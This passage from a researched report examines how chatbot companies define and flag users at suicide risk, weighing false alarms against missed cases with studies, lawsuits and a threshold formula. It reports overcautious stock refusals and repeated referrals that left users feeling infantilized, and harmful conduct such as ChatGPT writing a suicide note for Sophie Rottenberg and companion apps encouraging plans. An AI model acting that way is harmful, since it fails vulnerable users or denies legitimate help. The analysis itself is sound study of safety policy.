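The suicide rate in the high-risk group was 19 times the rate among other patients. But the model missed nearly all of the 179 suicides, even though the group was large enough to include them all. The model did much better when the researchers counted attempts as well, although its designers built it to predict deaths. REACH VET was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some cases in the high-risk group, but Harris and colleagues think this made little difference to their results.

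### Whether REACH VET helped

People often improve without help after a model flags them at their worst moment. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) accounted for this by also applying the model to records from before the programme, known as REACH VET, began. The share of high-risk patients with a documented suicide attempt was ten percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before it. Among similar patients from before the programme, the share fell by seven percentage points.

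When McCarthy and colleagues also allowed for changes among patients just below the threshold, they estimated that the programme reduced the share of patients with a documented attempt by two percentage points, or by five after adjusting for age and sex. High-risk patients were more likely to get a new safety plan and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits.

The programme had no detectable effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and again found no link with suicide deaths. Their two-year estimate was an 8% lower suicide rate, but the data were compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients.

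Both evaluations are largely the VA's assessment of its own programme. They give some support for concentrating help, at least as a way to prevent attempts. But VA clinicians can change a patient's treatment or book an appointment, while a chatbot company usually can't do either, so it might achieve less with a similar score.

### What "at risk of suicide" claims

A policy that refers to "users at risk of suicide" could be making several different claims, and each needs its own test.

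| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The conversation contains suicidal talk | Clinicians read the same conversation |
| The user is having suicidal thoughts | A clinician interviews the user soon afterwards |
| The user is likely to attempt suicide within a stated period | Researchers follow both flagged and unflagged users |
| An intervention will make an attempt less likely | Researchers compare similar users with and without the intervention |

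OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning describes the content of conversations. California requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, which concerns users' thoughts. A parent who receives an alert will probably take it as a prediction of what their child will do, even if the company has tested only whether its classifier agrees with clinicians about the text.

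A company would find it hard to test a forecast. ChatGPT has more than enough users for the large study that Dent and colleagues could not do, but death certificates do not record whether the person used ChatGPT. Researchers would have to link accounts to health and death records, presumably with users' consent, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused. Sending a questionnaire a month later would be easier, but it would miss users who had died.

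A company that has not done such a test can still report accurately what its classifier found. For the 29-year-old woman, that would be "no suicidal talk detected". Labelling her "low risk" would be a forecast, and a reviewer could conclude from it that she was safe.

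## What it costs to include too many people

Because suicide attempts are rare, most people a system flags as likely to attempt suicide will not do so. How the mistake affects them depends on what happens next. There is some evidence about stock replies and about telling other people, but almost none about identity checks or police visits that a chatbot company has triggered.

### An unneeded banner

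Studies that asked people directly about suicide suggest that mentioning it to someone who isn't suicidal does not give them the idea. In a trial described in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, students completed a survey either with or without questions about suicide. The two groups reported similar distress afterwards and similar rates of suicidal thoughts two days later. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports the same conclusion from a 2026 study of younger children. A banner with a helpline number is less intrusive than a question, so it is unlikely to do more harm.

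People might also stop noticing a banner they see too often, but nobody appears to have measured this for chatbots. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most of those whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help thought that it should, so an unneeded banner may do little harm. However, people who had received such suggestions more frequently were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional, so banners may also do little for the people who need them.

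### A stock reply in place of help

A stock reply is worse for the user than a banner because the user does not get the answer they wanted. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, although he could manage a couple when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what the company would do with what he had told it. Another user said that refusals made her feel ashamed.

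Participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint. Most examples came from online complaints, so typical refusals might score higher. The professionals generally defended referrals because they thought a chatbot's own advice in a crisis was too unpredictable, but one warned that a hopeless person might conclude even the AI did not want to help.

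Stock replies seem to be common. In the survey of 202 adults, 81% had received generic or repetitive replies, and people who received more of them reported worse outcomes after their conversations. That could be because the replies upset them, or because people in more distress receive more stock replies.

### When the user declines help

Users can decline a referral whether or not they needed it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested how 17 chatbots from eight companies respond when this happens in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). They ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September and published the results in October.

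Each conversation opened with a statement, adapted from the Columbia scale, expressing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a friend, the simulated user declined and said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply still recommended outside help, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history for ten messages.

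Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they varied widely in how long they kept recommending it. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. The table shows seven of the 17 chatbots.

| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral after all ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
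|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76.0% |

The main measure can understate a chatbot's concern, because it counted a chatbot as having stopped recommending help after one reply without a referral. By that measure, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped immediately, but it always asked about the user's safety and usually recommended help again later. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its recommendation but rarely asked whether the user was safe.

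Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked why the user was refusing it. Chatbots that stopped urging it sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner, and in OpenAI's two pairs the number of refusals the chatbot persisted through fell by about half.

Nepal and colleagues tested the models directly, without the instructions and safeguards that companies add to their apps. Common Sense Media's *Claude*, which tested earlier Claude models in Anthropic's app, found that Claude held firm when testers in crisis pushed back. The app's extra safeguards could explain the difference, but so could the different models and conversations.

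The simulated users had all expressed suicidal thoughts, so the study measured how chatbots treat people they have flagged correctly. Someone flagged by mistake would probably explain the misunderstanding instead of asking to keep talking. If the chatbot responded to that explanation with ten more referrals, the user would have good reason to stop using it.

### Lost answers and identity checks

The novelist could lose help with her book if a chatbot treated her character's despair as her own. No study appears to have measured how often this happens to writers, although Ash's tendency not to answer even harmless questions about suicide suggests that users can easily be denied information. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues wanted to discuss how a prayer might work in a ritual, and ChatGPT replied that it could not break curses. She found such replies insulting and thought they reflected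 Western assumptions about religion. A user switched to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. People who switch also lose whatever protection the first company offered.

Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers can recover their access by proving their age, but there seems to be no published estimate of how many refuse and accept the restrictions. When Common Sense Media's testers avoided Claude's questions about their age, Claude treated them as teenagers. This was correct because the testers were playing teenagers, but an adult who avoided the questions on principle would presumably be treated the same way.

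### A stranger reading the conversation

People reveal less about suicidal thoughts when someone can connect their answers with their name. In *Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening* (2017), soldiers attending a health reassessment also completed two questionnaires. On the anonymous one, 5.1% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.0% on the one linked to their reassessment and 0.9% in the reassessment itself. Comparing the two questionnaires is fairer, since the reassessment may have asked about suicide differently. Soldiers may also have more to lose than most people by disclosing suicidal thoughts, including their careers.

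How honestly people answer can also depend on who will see their answers. Palmer, Patterson and Tuomainen (2026), in *Identification Matters*, asked 12,377 pupils in England whether they would respond differently to a well-being survey if others could see their answers. Among secondary pupils, 19.3% said they would be less honest or less likely to take part if their school could see them, and the same share said this about their parents. The figure was 14.1% for an outside professional, the closest equivalent to a company's reviewer. Pupils with poor well-being had about three times the odds of saying this, so a survey that identified pupils would have missed many of those it was most important to find. The pupils were predicting their own behaviour, and some might have answered honestly after all.

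Many people tell software things they would not tell a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them on the phone less than 24 hours later. Some may have felt better by then, but probably not most. Young adults quoted in *Automated Digital Safety Planning Interventions for Young Adults* wanted assurance that nobody would read their text messages without consent. If chatbot users learn that staff may read their conversations, they may become as guarded as the people in the study were on the phone.

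### An alert to a relative

An alert goes to the people users are often hiding their distress from. In the survey of 202 adults, the most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. A false alert worries those people needlessly. It may also reveal that the user confides in a chatbot. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, most of the young people who did so had kept it to themselves.

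Teenagers may stay silent if they think what they say will trigger an alert. In *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, Fox, Bettis and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had received mental-health treatment and had a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The most common reason they gave for hiding this history from a doctor or therapist was fear that a parent would find out. Those whose therapist had told a parent without involving them said they were less likely to confide again. They also got on less well with their parents, though some of those relationships may have been poor beforehand.

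Fox and colleagues also cite a 2003 study that comes closer to measuring the effect of a warning. Adolescents were 7% less likely to report suicidal thoughts if the consent form said that researchers might have to tell their parents or professionals. A company could reasonably accept this modest effect if the alerts prevented enough harm. In a survey of 513 young people who had been in therapy, summarised in Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth*, 39% had never told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts, most commonly because they doubted the clinician would keep them confidential.

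Even people at high risk may not want a chatbot to involve anyone else. When the 202 adults ranked six possible replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, 22% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred crisis resources or a handover to a longer conversation with the chatbot. Those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference between the two. People at high risk may therefore avoid a chatbot known for sending alerts. Alerts could still be right for them, since people in danger may refuse help they need.

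There seems to be no published count of mistaken alerts from chatbots to relatives, or of what happened afterwards.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched Radar, a free app that scanned the tweets of people a subscriber followed on Twitter for phrases that suggested distress. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. It did not ask for the consent of the person who wrote the tweet or tell them about the alert, even though the subscriber could be a stranger to them.

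Many of the objections came from people with mental-health problems, who used Twitter to support one another and thought they would have to censor themselves. A petition quoted in the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* warned that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to target people when they were especially low. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to Civil Society's *Data from controversial Samaritans app to be deleted*. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015.

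In a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the UK's data protection regulator disagreed with Samaritans' argument that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. It said that organisations must use even public information fairly, and that people would not expect their words to trigger an email from a suicide prevention charity. The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and had probably not complied with the law. It had received no complaints showing that anyone had suffered damage, but the app had run for little more than a week.

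The letter also cited press reports that only 4% of Radar's alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for every genuine alert. More accurate software would have prevented many false alarms, but it would not have solved the problem of consent, and accurate alerts would have been even more useful to bullies.

Unlike Radar, ChatGPT's trusted contact feature lets the person at risk choose who may receive an alert, but it can still send one by mistake. If ChatGPT misread the widower's remark about his affairs, his daughter could get a frightening message about a will, though only if he had named her as his contact.

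### A police visit

The most drastic intervention is to send police or an ambulance to someone's home. No study appears to have counted how many of these visits chatbot companies have caused by mistake, or how many injuries resulted. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, so there may have been few. But Tang and colleagues cite news reports of American families who called for mental-health help and got a police response that ended badly. One of their interviewees warned that contacting the 988 Lifeline unnecessarily could bring police to the door for a welfare check. The line had once checked her location, which she felt was an invasion of privacy, and she said this risk made the line less useful to her.

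There is better evidence that people conceal suicidal thoughts because they fear losing their freedom. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) studied 107 therapy clients who had hidden such thoughts from their therapist. Nearly three-quarters said they did so because of practical consequences, most often being sent to hospital against their will. Of the 64 who answered questions about what would help, nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or somehow controlled. Many wanted to know what would lead to hospitalization, so a company might lose less trust if it explained exactly when it would contact anyone.

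Other research gives more weight to shame. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports two US surveys in which about 37% of people who had been suicidal had kept it from a clinician. Embarrassment was the most common reason people gave for withholding information, but those answers also covered depression, abuse and sexual assault, which don't carry the same risk of being sent to hospital.

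A good classifier can lose its benefit if users stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. In an invented example, 500 people would tell a chatbot about such thoughts, and a classifier flags 80% of them, or 400. If news of police visits leads 100 of the 500 to say nothing, the classifier would have to flag all of the remaining 400 to find as many people as before. Nobody appears to have compared what users disclosed before and after a company introduced alerts, but the 29-year-old woman may already be one of the people who keep quiet about such thoughts.

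### Paternalism and stigma

Critics of labelling adults as vulnerable object that it is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. The argument has five premises:

1. Adults who can understand a decision and weigh its consequences are entitled to make it, even unwisely.
2. A flag does not show that someone lacks this ability, only that they resemble people at risk.
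3. After a flag, the company restricts the user or tells others about them, for their own good and without asking.
4. Doing this to a capable adult is wrong unless it prevents serious harm that a milder step would not.
5. Most flagged adults were not going to come to serious harm.

If all five are true, the company wrongs most of the people it flags. The stigma that critics of lists describe is a separate objection, and it would insult the adult with bipolar disorder while they are well.

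Defenders of intervention can dispute the second premise, because despair may distort someone's judgement for a few hours. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right. Defenders can also answer the fifth premise by arguing that a company does not know in advance which flags are mistaken, so it has to judge the rule by its effects on everyone. The third premise may be too generous to companies. Tang and colleagues suggest that laws such as California's encourage standard replies that are easy to defend legally. A user who gets one for that reason is made worse off for the company's benefit, which is harder to justify than paternalism.

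The simplest reply is that a mild intervention restricts nobody, so the third premise is false. This reply is convincing for a banner. The user can dismiss it, and it implies little about them because it appears to anyone who mentions suicide. The reply is less convincing for interventions that are harder to undo.

| Intervention | What a wrongly flagged user loses | Whether they can undo it |
|---|---|---|
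| Banner | A moment | Yes, by dismissing it |
| Stock reply | The answer they wanted | Sometimes, by explaining and asking again |
| Restricted content | Some information or fiction | Sometimes, for example by proving their age |
| Identity check | Some privacy | No, although the checking company may delete the images |
| Human review | The privacy of the conversation | No |
| Alert to a relative | Control over who knows | No, although they can explain the mistake |
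| Police visit | Privacy and possibly freedom | No |

The defence of including too many people begins to fail when the chatbot gives a stock reply, because the user loses something they asked for. It fails completely for human review and more intrusive measures, because the user cannot make a stranger or a relative forget what they have learned. The company then needs a different justification, such as the user's prior consent or strong evidence of serious danger. A classifier that recognises suicidal talk does not provide that evidence by itself.

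## What it costs to miss people, and where to set the threshold

A company that raises its threshold will send fewer mistaken alerts but miss more people who need help. If about 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, a classifier that missed a tenth of them would miss 120,000 people. Nobody knows how many suicide attempts intervening with those people would have prevented.

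A safety system can miss someone even when its classifier makes no errors. A chatbot may detect that a user is suicidal and still respond badly, and a policy may define vulnerability so narrowly that it leaves out people at risk.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. In the months before, she had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Her family learned of this months after her death, when the friend looked through her laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the nearly 1,800 pages of conversations for NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

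Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as finding recipes, editing job applications and choosing a name for a puppy. She had also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her for sharing them and gave her a six-step plan, which included seeking professional help and calling the 988 Lifeline. It is unclear whether she called. ChatGPT at first refused to write a suicide note, but later wrote the one she left for her parents.

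Unlike the invented woman of the same age, Rottenberg stated her suicidal thoughts openly, and ChatGPT recognised them. A test that checked only for recognition and a helpline number would have passed that reply. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have asked about the suicidal thoughts first, including when they had come that day and what had happened just before them. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist.

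Reiley believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from confiding in other people, and that her daughter might otherwise be alive. That is possible, but the conversations can't show what Rottenberg would have done without ChatGPT. She might have told somebody or, like many of the therapy clients who hid suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, told nobody. Her parents decided not to sue. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts.

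OpenAI introduced the trusted contact feature 15 months after Rottenberg died. It could have helped her only if she had named someone and that person had agreed, but she was hiding her thoughts from the obvious candidates. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, called the feature a small step in the right direction. She warned that a user may feel worse if the chosen person does not accept the invitation, and she would like a trained human to be able to join the conversation.

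### What eight states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits, which share long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI's products were harmful and that the company made unfounded claims about their safety.

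The states allege that ChatGPT earns users' trust by being agreeable and imitating compassion, then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they are suing under consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Arizona claims that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities, an allegation that resembles Reiley's concern about her daughter.

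OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT. It added that "no system can be perfect" and promised to develop more safeguards with experts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that the company also said teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average does not show how long the most distressed teenagers spend on ChatGPT.

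The states still have to prove their allegations, some of which depend on allegations by other people. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, and by others who say it told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. Chat records could establish what ChatGPT wrote, but it would be harder to prove that its replies caused a death. A state could probably win on misleading safety claims without proving that.

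If the second family's account is right, their son came to harm because he trusted bad advice. A classifier looking for suicidal talk might have found none.

### Companion chatbots in a crisis

Courts may take years to decide these cases, but researchers can already test how chatbots respond to someone in crisis. Liao, Lim and colleagues did so in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026). Most of them work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and one works for FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. They tested the chatbots through their public interfaces, so the results reflect safeguards that studies of the underlying models leave out.

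A language model played six people: a teenage boy, a teenage girl, a young man, a young woman, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. Each appeared at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts but no specific plan, then with an explicit plan. The researchers tested three Character.AI characters (a "best friend", a "therapist" and a "bully cheerleader"), the companion app Replika and four general chatbots. They ran ten 20-turn conversations for every combination, 960 in total.

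Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated how well each chatbot recognised the risk and checked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with harmful beliefs, shaming the user, replacing professional care and encouraging a plan. The table combines both stages.

| Chatbot | Conversations in which it fully recognised the risk | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
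|---|---|---|
| Companion apps (Character.AI and Replika) | 44–58% | 77–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |

Companion apps were also far worse at directing people to help. The researchers put the apps' crisis-referral coverage, apparently the share of conversations that included a referral, at 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. A user could therefore tell a companion app about suicidal thoughts and not be referred to a crisis service.

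Grok's results show that recognising risk is not enough to prevent harmful behaviour. Grok fully recognised the risk more often than any companion app, yet it produced about as much harmful behaviour as Replika, an average of 12 instances per conversation. Across the general chatbots, better recognition was only weakly correlated with less harmful behaviour (−0.165, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Even Claude Sonnet 5, which had the best results, behaved harmfully at least once in 47% of conversations.

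The companion apps became more harmful when the user had a plan. Replika's average rose from 6 instances per conversation to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Full recognition by the Character.AI characters dropped from 62–88% of conversations to 17–28%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because a conversation did not count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed even one message about a plan or an attempt. This rule would mostly affect the planning stage.

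The judge's accuracy is uncertain. Six professionals reviewed the definitions it used, but Liao and colleagues do not report comparing its labels with human readings of the conversations. They also tested only three of the tens of millions of characters on Character.AI, and chose the bully because it was hostile. However, the companion apps' shortfall in crisis referrals is too large for a modest error rate to explain.

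Conversations between the elderly widow with a plan and the bully had the highest average, at 33.4 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation. American age rules would give her no extra protection. Character.AI had already announced an end to open-ended conversations for under-18s, so the results for the teenage characters matter most for minors whom an age check has missed, such as the 16-year-old with a false date of birth.

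### Advice that is safe for most people

All the simulated users in that test were suicidal. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, studied ordinary questions about health and money, where the same advice can be safe for one person and harmful to another. Tips on managing with less sleep might help most teachers who ask how to get through a week of late-night marking, but for the adult with bipolar disorder, losing sleep could bring on a manic episode.

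The researchers used Reddit posts to write 48 questions that anyone might ask. Healthcare workers and financial advisers then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation, chronic illness or difficulty using technology. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without knowing anything about the clients.

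OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again with a client's profile. The table gives approximate scores.

| Client's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5–6 |
| Medium, money questions | 5 | 5 |
| Medium, health questions | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

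For a highly vulnerable client, the same answers went from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". The pattern was similar for all three chatbots and both subjects. A safety test based on an average user could therefore give a chatbot a good score while missing the people for whom its advice is most dangerous.

Real users often reveal something about themselves, which might let a chatbot adapt its advice. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic which facts they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals per topic which facts mattered most for safe advice. On average, the two groups' top five lists shared 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money.

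For highly vulnerable clients, the extra facts raised the rating from 3 to almost 4, still about one point lower than the rating without the profile. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant made no significant difference. Users already expected to mention most of those facts, so telling them what to disclose might not help much.

The study did not measure harm to anyone. A language model did all the rating, and the researchers did not check its ratings against those of experts. It may have given any answer a lower rating when the client's profile listed hardships, whether or not the advice was dangerous. It was also given 14 facts about each client, while the chatbot never had more than five, so some gap was likely. The ratings did improve when the chatbots had more information, so they probably depended on the answers as well as the profiles.

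Even so, the results show a problem with definitions limited to suicide and psychosis. Someone with a chronic illness, little money and no one to ask for advice may be highly vulnerable to a bad answer without fitting either category. Adding emotional reliance to the definition, as OpenAI does, would still leave them out. A classifier that applied any of these definitions perfectly would miss them.

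Adding debt and chronic illness to the list would cover too many people, most of whom need no protection when they ask for a recipe. The risk comes from the combination of the person and the question, as Weilnhammer and colleagues found in their audit. A chatbot could instead ask about savings before it recommends an investment, or about medication before it suggests a diet.

### Deriving a threshold

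A company still has to decide how certain it should be before it intervenes. Suppose p is the probability that a flag is right, C is the harm done by a needless intervention, and B is the good a needed intervention does for the person, minus any harm it does them.

Intervening gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Compared with doing nothing, the average gain is:

pB − (1 − p)C

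The company should intervene when this is greater than zero, which means that pB must be greater than C − pC. Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + B) > C, and therefore:

p > C / (C + B)

Only the ratio between C and B matters, so we can set C to 1 for a needless banner. If B is 1,000 for a needed banner, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If C is 50 for a needless alert to a relative and B is 1,000 for a needed one, the threshold is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. The company would accept up to 1,000 needless banners for each useful one, but only 20 needless alerts for each useful alert. These values are invented to show how the formula works.

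Any alert threshold implies a number for the value of preventing a suicide, though some people will object to setting one. A company that alerts relatives only when a flag is at least 50% likely to be right is treating a missed alert as just as bad as a needless one. With a threshold of 5%, it treats a missed alert as 19 times as bad. If it gave preventing a suicide infinite value, the threshold would fall to zero and it would send alerts about everyone.

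The formula requires a probability, and a classifier's score is not one. To convert scores into probabilities, a company would have to check a sample of flags at each score and calculate the fraction that were correct. The definition of a correct flag must also be the same for p and B. If p is the probability that someone is planning suicide, B has to be the average benefit of intervening with people who are planning suicide, including those who would never have made an attempt.

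A classifier's overall positive predictive value also doesn't show whether every flag justifies an alert. The classifier that flagged 1,350 true cases and 9,985 other users was right about 12% of the time, well above the 4.8% threshold. But if the 2,000 highest scores include 1,000 of the true cases, the other 9,335 flags include only 350, or about 3.7%, which is below the threshold.

| Flagged users | Share who are true cases | Total benefit of alerts | Total cost of needless alerts | Net gain |
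|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 highest scores | 50% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Other 9,335 | 3.7% | 350,000 | 449,250 | −99,250 |

The company should send alerts only for the first group. Alerts for the second group would do more harm than good on average, even though the classifier's overall figure looks high enough.

### Why each intervention needs its own threshold

Suppose 1 in 100 people who make a certain remark is at risk. With the same invented values, showing all 100 a banner would do 1,000 units of good and 99 of harm. Alerting all their relatives would also do 1,000 units of good, but 4,950 of harm. Using a threshold of 0.1% for both responses would therefore trigger far too many alerts, and using 4.8% for both would withhold banners worth showing.

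The widower's comment about putting his affairs in order could be a remark of this kind. At a probability of 1%, the chatbot could show him a banner or ask what he meant, but it should not alert his daughter. If he answered that he had updated his will after his wife's death, the probability would fall. If he said he did not expect to be here by Christmas and would not explain why, it might rise above the threshold for an alert.

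Both thresholds are for choosing between an intervention and doing nothing, but a company can usually choose between several interventions. If a banner and an alert each had a benefit of 1,000, the banner would always be better because its cost is lower. An alert is worth sending only if it does more good than a banner. If the alert's benefit were 3,000, choosing it over the banner would add 2,000 in benefit and 49 in cost, so the threshold would be 49/2,049, or about 2.4%.

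The harm an alert can do also differs between people. An alert about a wrongly flagged user may lead to an awkward phone call if it goes to a supportive sister, but an alert to an abusive parent could put a teenager in danger. A company that knew of such a danger could set a higher threshold for that user or choose a different intervention, but it usually does not know.

### The benefit nobody has measured

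The formula's main weakness is that nobody has measured B for any chatbot intervention. The next table shows how much the threshold depends on B.

| Benefit of a needed intervention (B) | Threshold for a banner (C = 1) | Threshold for an alert (C = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

A company could defend almost any threshold for an alert by choosing a value from this table. A banner that people ignore may have a benefit (B) closer to 10 than to 1,000, in which case the company should show it much less often. If an alert made a suicidal person stop confiding in anyone, B could even be negative, and no degree of certainty would then justify sending it.

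One way to estimate B is to break it into parts. Suppose that 1% of correctly flagged people would otherwise attempt suicide in the next few days, and that an alert prevents one in ten of those attempts. Alerts would then prevent one attempt per 1,000 people correctly flagged. For B to be 1,000, preventing one attempt would have to be worth as much as avoiding a million needless banners, before subtracting any harm from the alerts. Many people would accept that exchange, but the two percentages are much more doubtful because they too are invented.

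The closest evidence of a benefit, the modest fall in suicide attempts under REACH VET, comes from a programme run by clinicians, whereas a relative who gets a short message may not know what to do. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of trusted contacts, but it did not say how many people had chosen one or how often they used the feature.

Companies could measure some of this by varying the threshold for banners slightly at random and comparing how many users contact a helpline, although a call does not prove that the banner helped. Withholding alerts at random would be harder to justify, so researchers could instead compare users just above and just below the alert threshold, who should be otherwise similar. This would be difficult with ChatGPT because human reviewers decide each case, and their reasons for sending an alert may also predict how the user will do.

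The formula also treats each flag separately, but a policy can affect people who are never flagged. If news of mistaken alerts led other users to hide suicidal thoughts, C would not include that harm. A company would have to estimate the harm for the whole policy and add a share of it to each needless alert, which would raise the threshold.

A company may also set the threshold to limit its own costs rather than harm to its users. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle states' claims about children's safety on its social media platforms, as Levy reported. A settlement that large gives other companies a strong reason to avoid missing anyone. A wrongly flagged user is much less likely to sue, so the threshold that costs a company least could be lower than the one that is best for its users. But a company may ignore people in debt or poor health, because the law does not require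 it to look for them.

The 29-year-old woman is still very hard to help with any threshold. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask the same practical questions is planning suicide. A flag would then have a 0.01% chance of being right, a tenth of the illustrative threshold for a banner, so under the formula the company would do nothing. It would show a banner if B were above 10,000, which no evidence rules out. If an extra sentence in the answer did as much good as a banner with a twentieth of the burden, the threshold would be 0.005%, and everyone who asked those questions would see the sentence.

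## Protecting everyone, or letting users identify themselves

A threshold low enough to flag the 29-year-old woman would also flag everyone else who asked the same practical questions, so the company would hardly be sorting users. It could go further and give every user the safer behaviour. It could also let people choose whether they want extra protection, or replace the single category "vulnerable" with several tiers with different safeguards.

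### Many people at small risk

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In the figures he used, women under 30 were the least likely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had about half of all such babies because they had most of the births. Women aged 40 and over, who were at much higher risk, had 13%.

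In an invented example, a chatbot has a million users, 10,000 of whom each have a 1 in 100 chance of some harm. The table compares a policy of identifying all 10,000 and halving their risk with one of changing the chatbot so that everyone's risk falls by a tenth.

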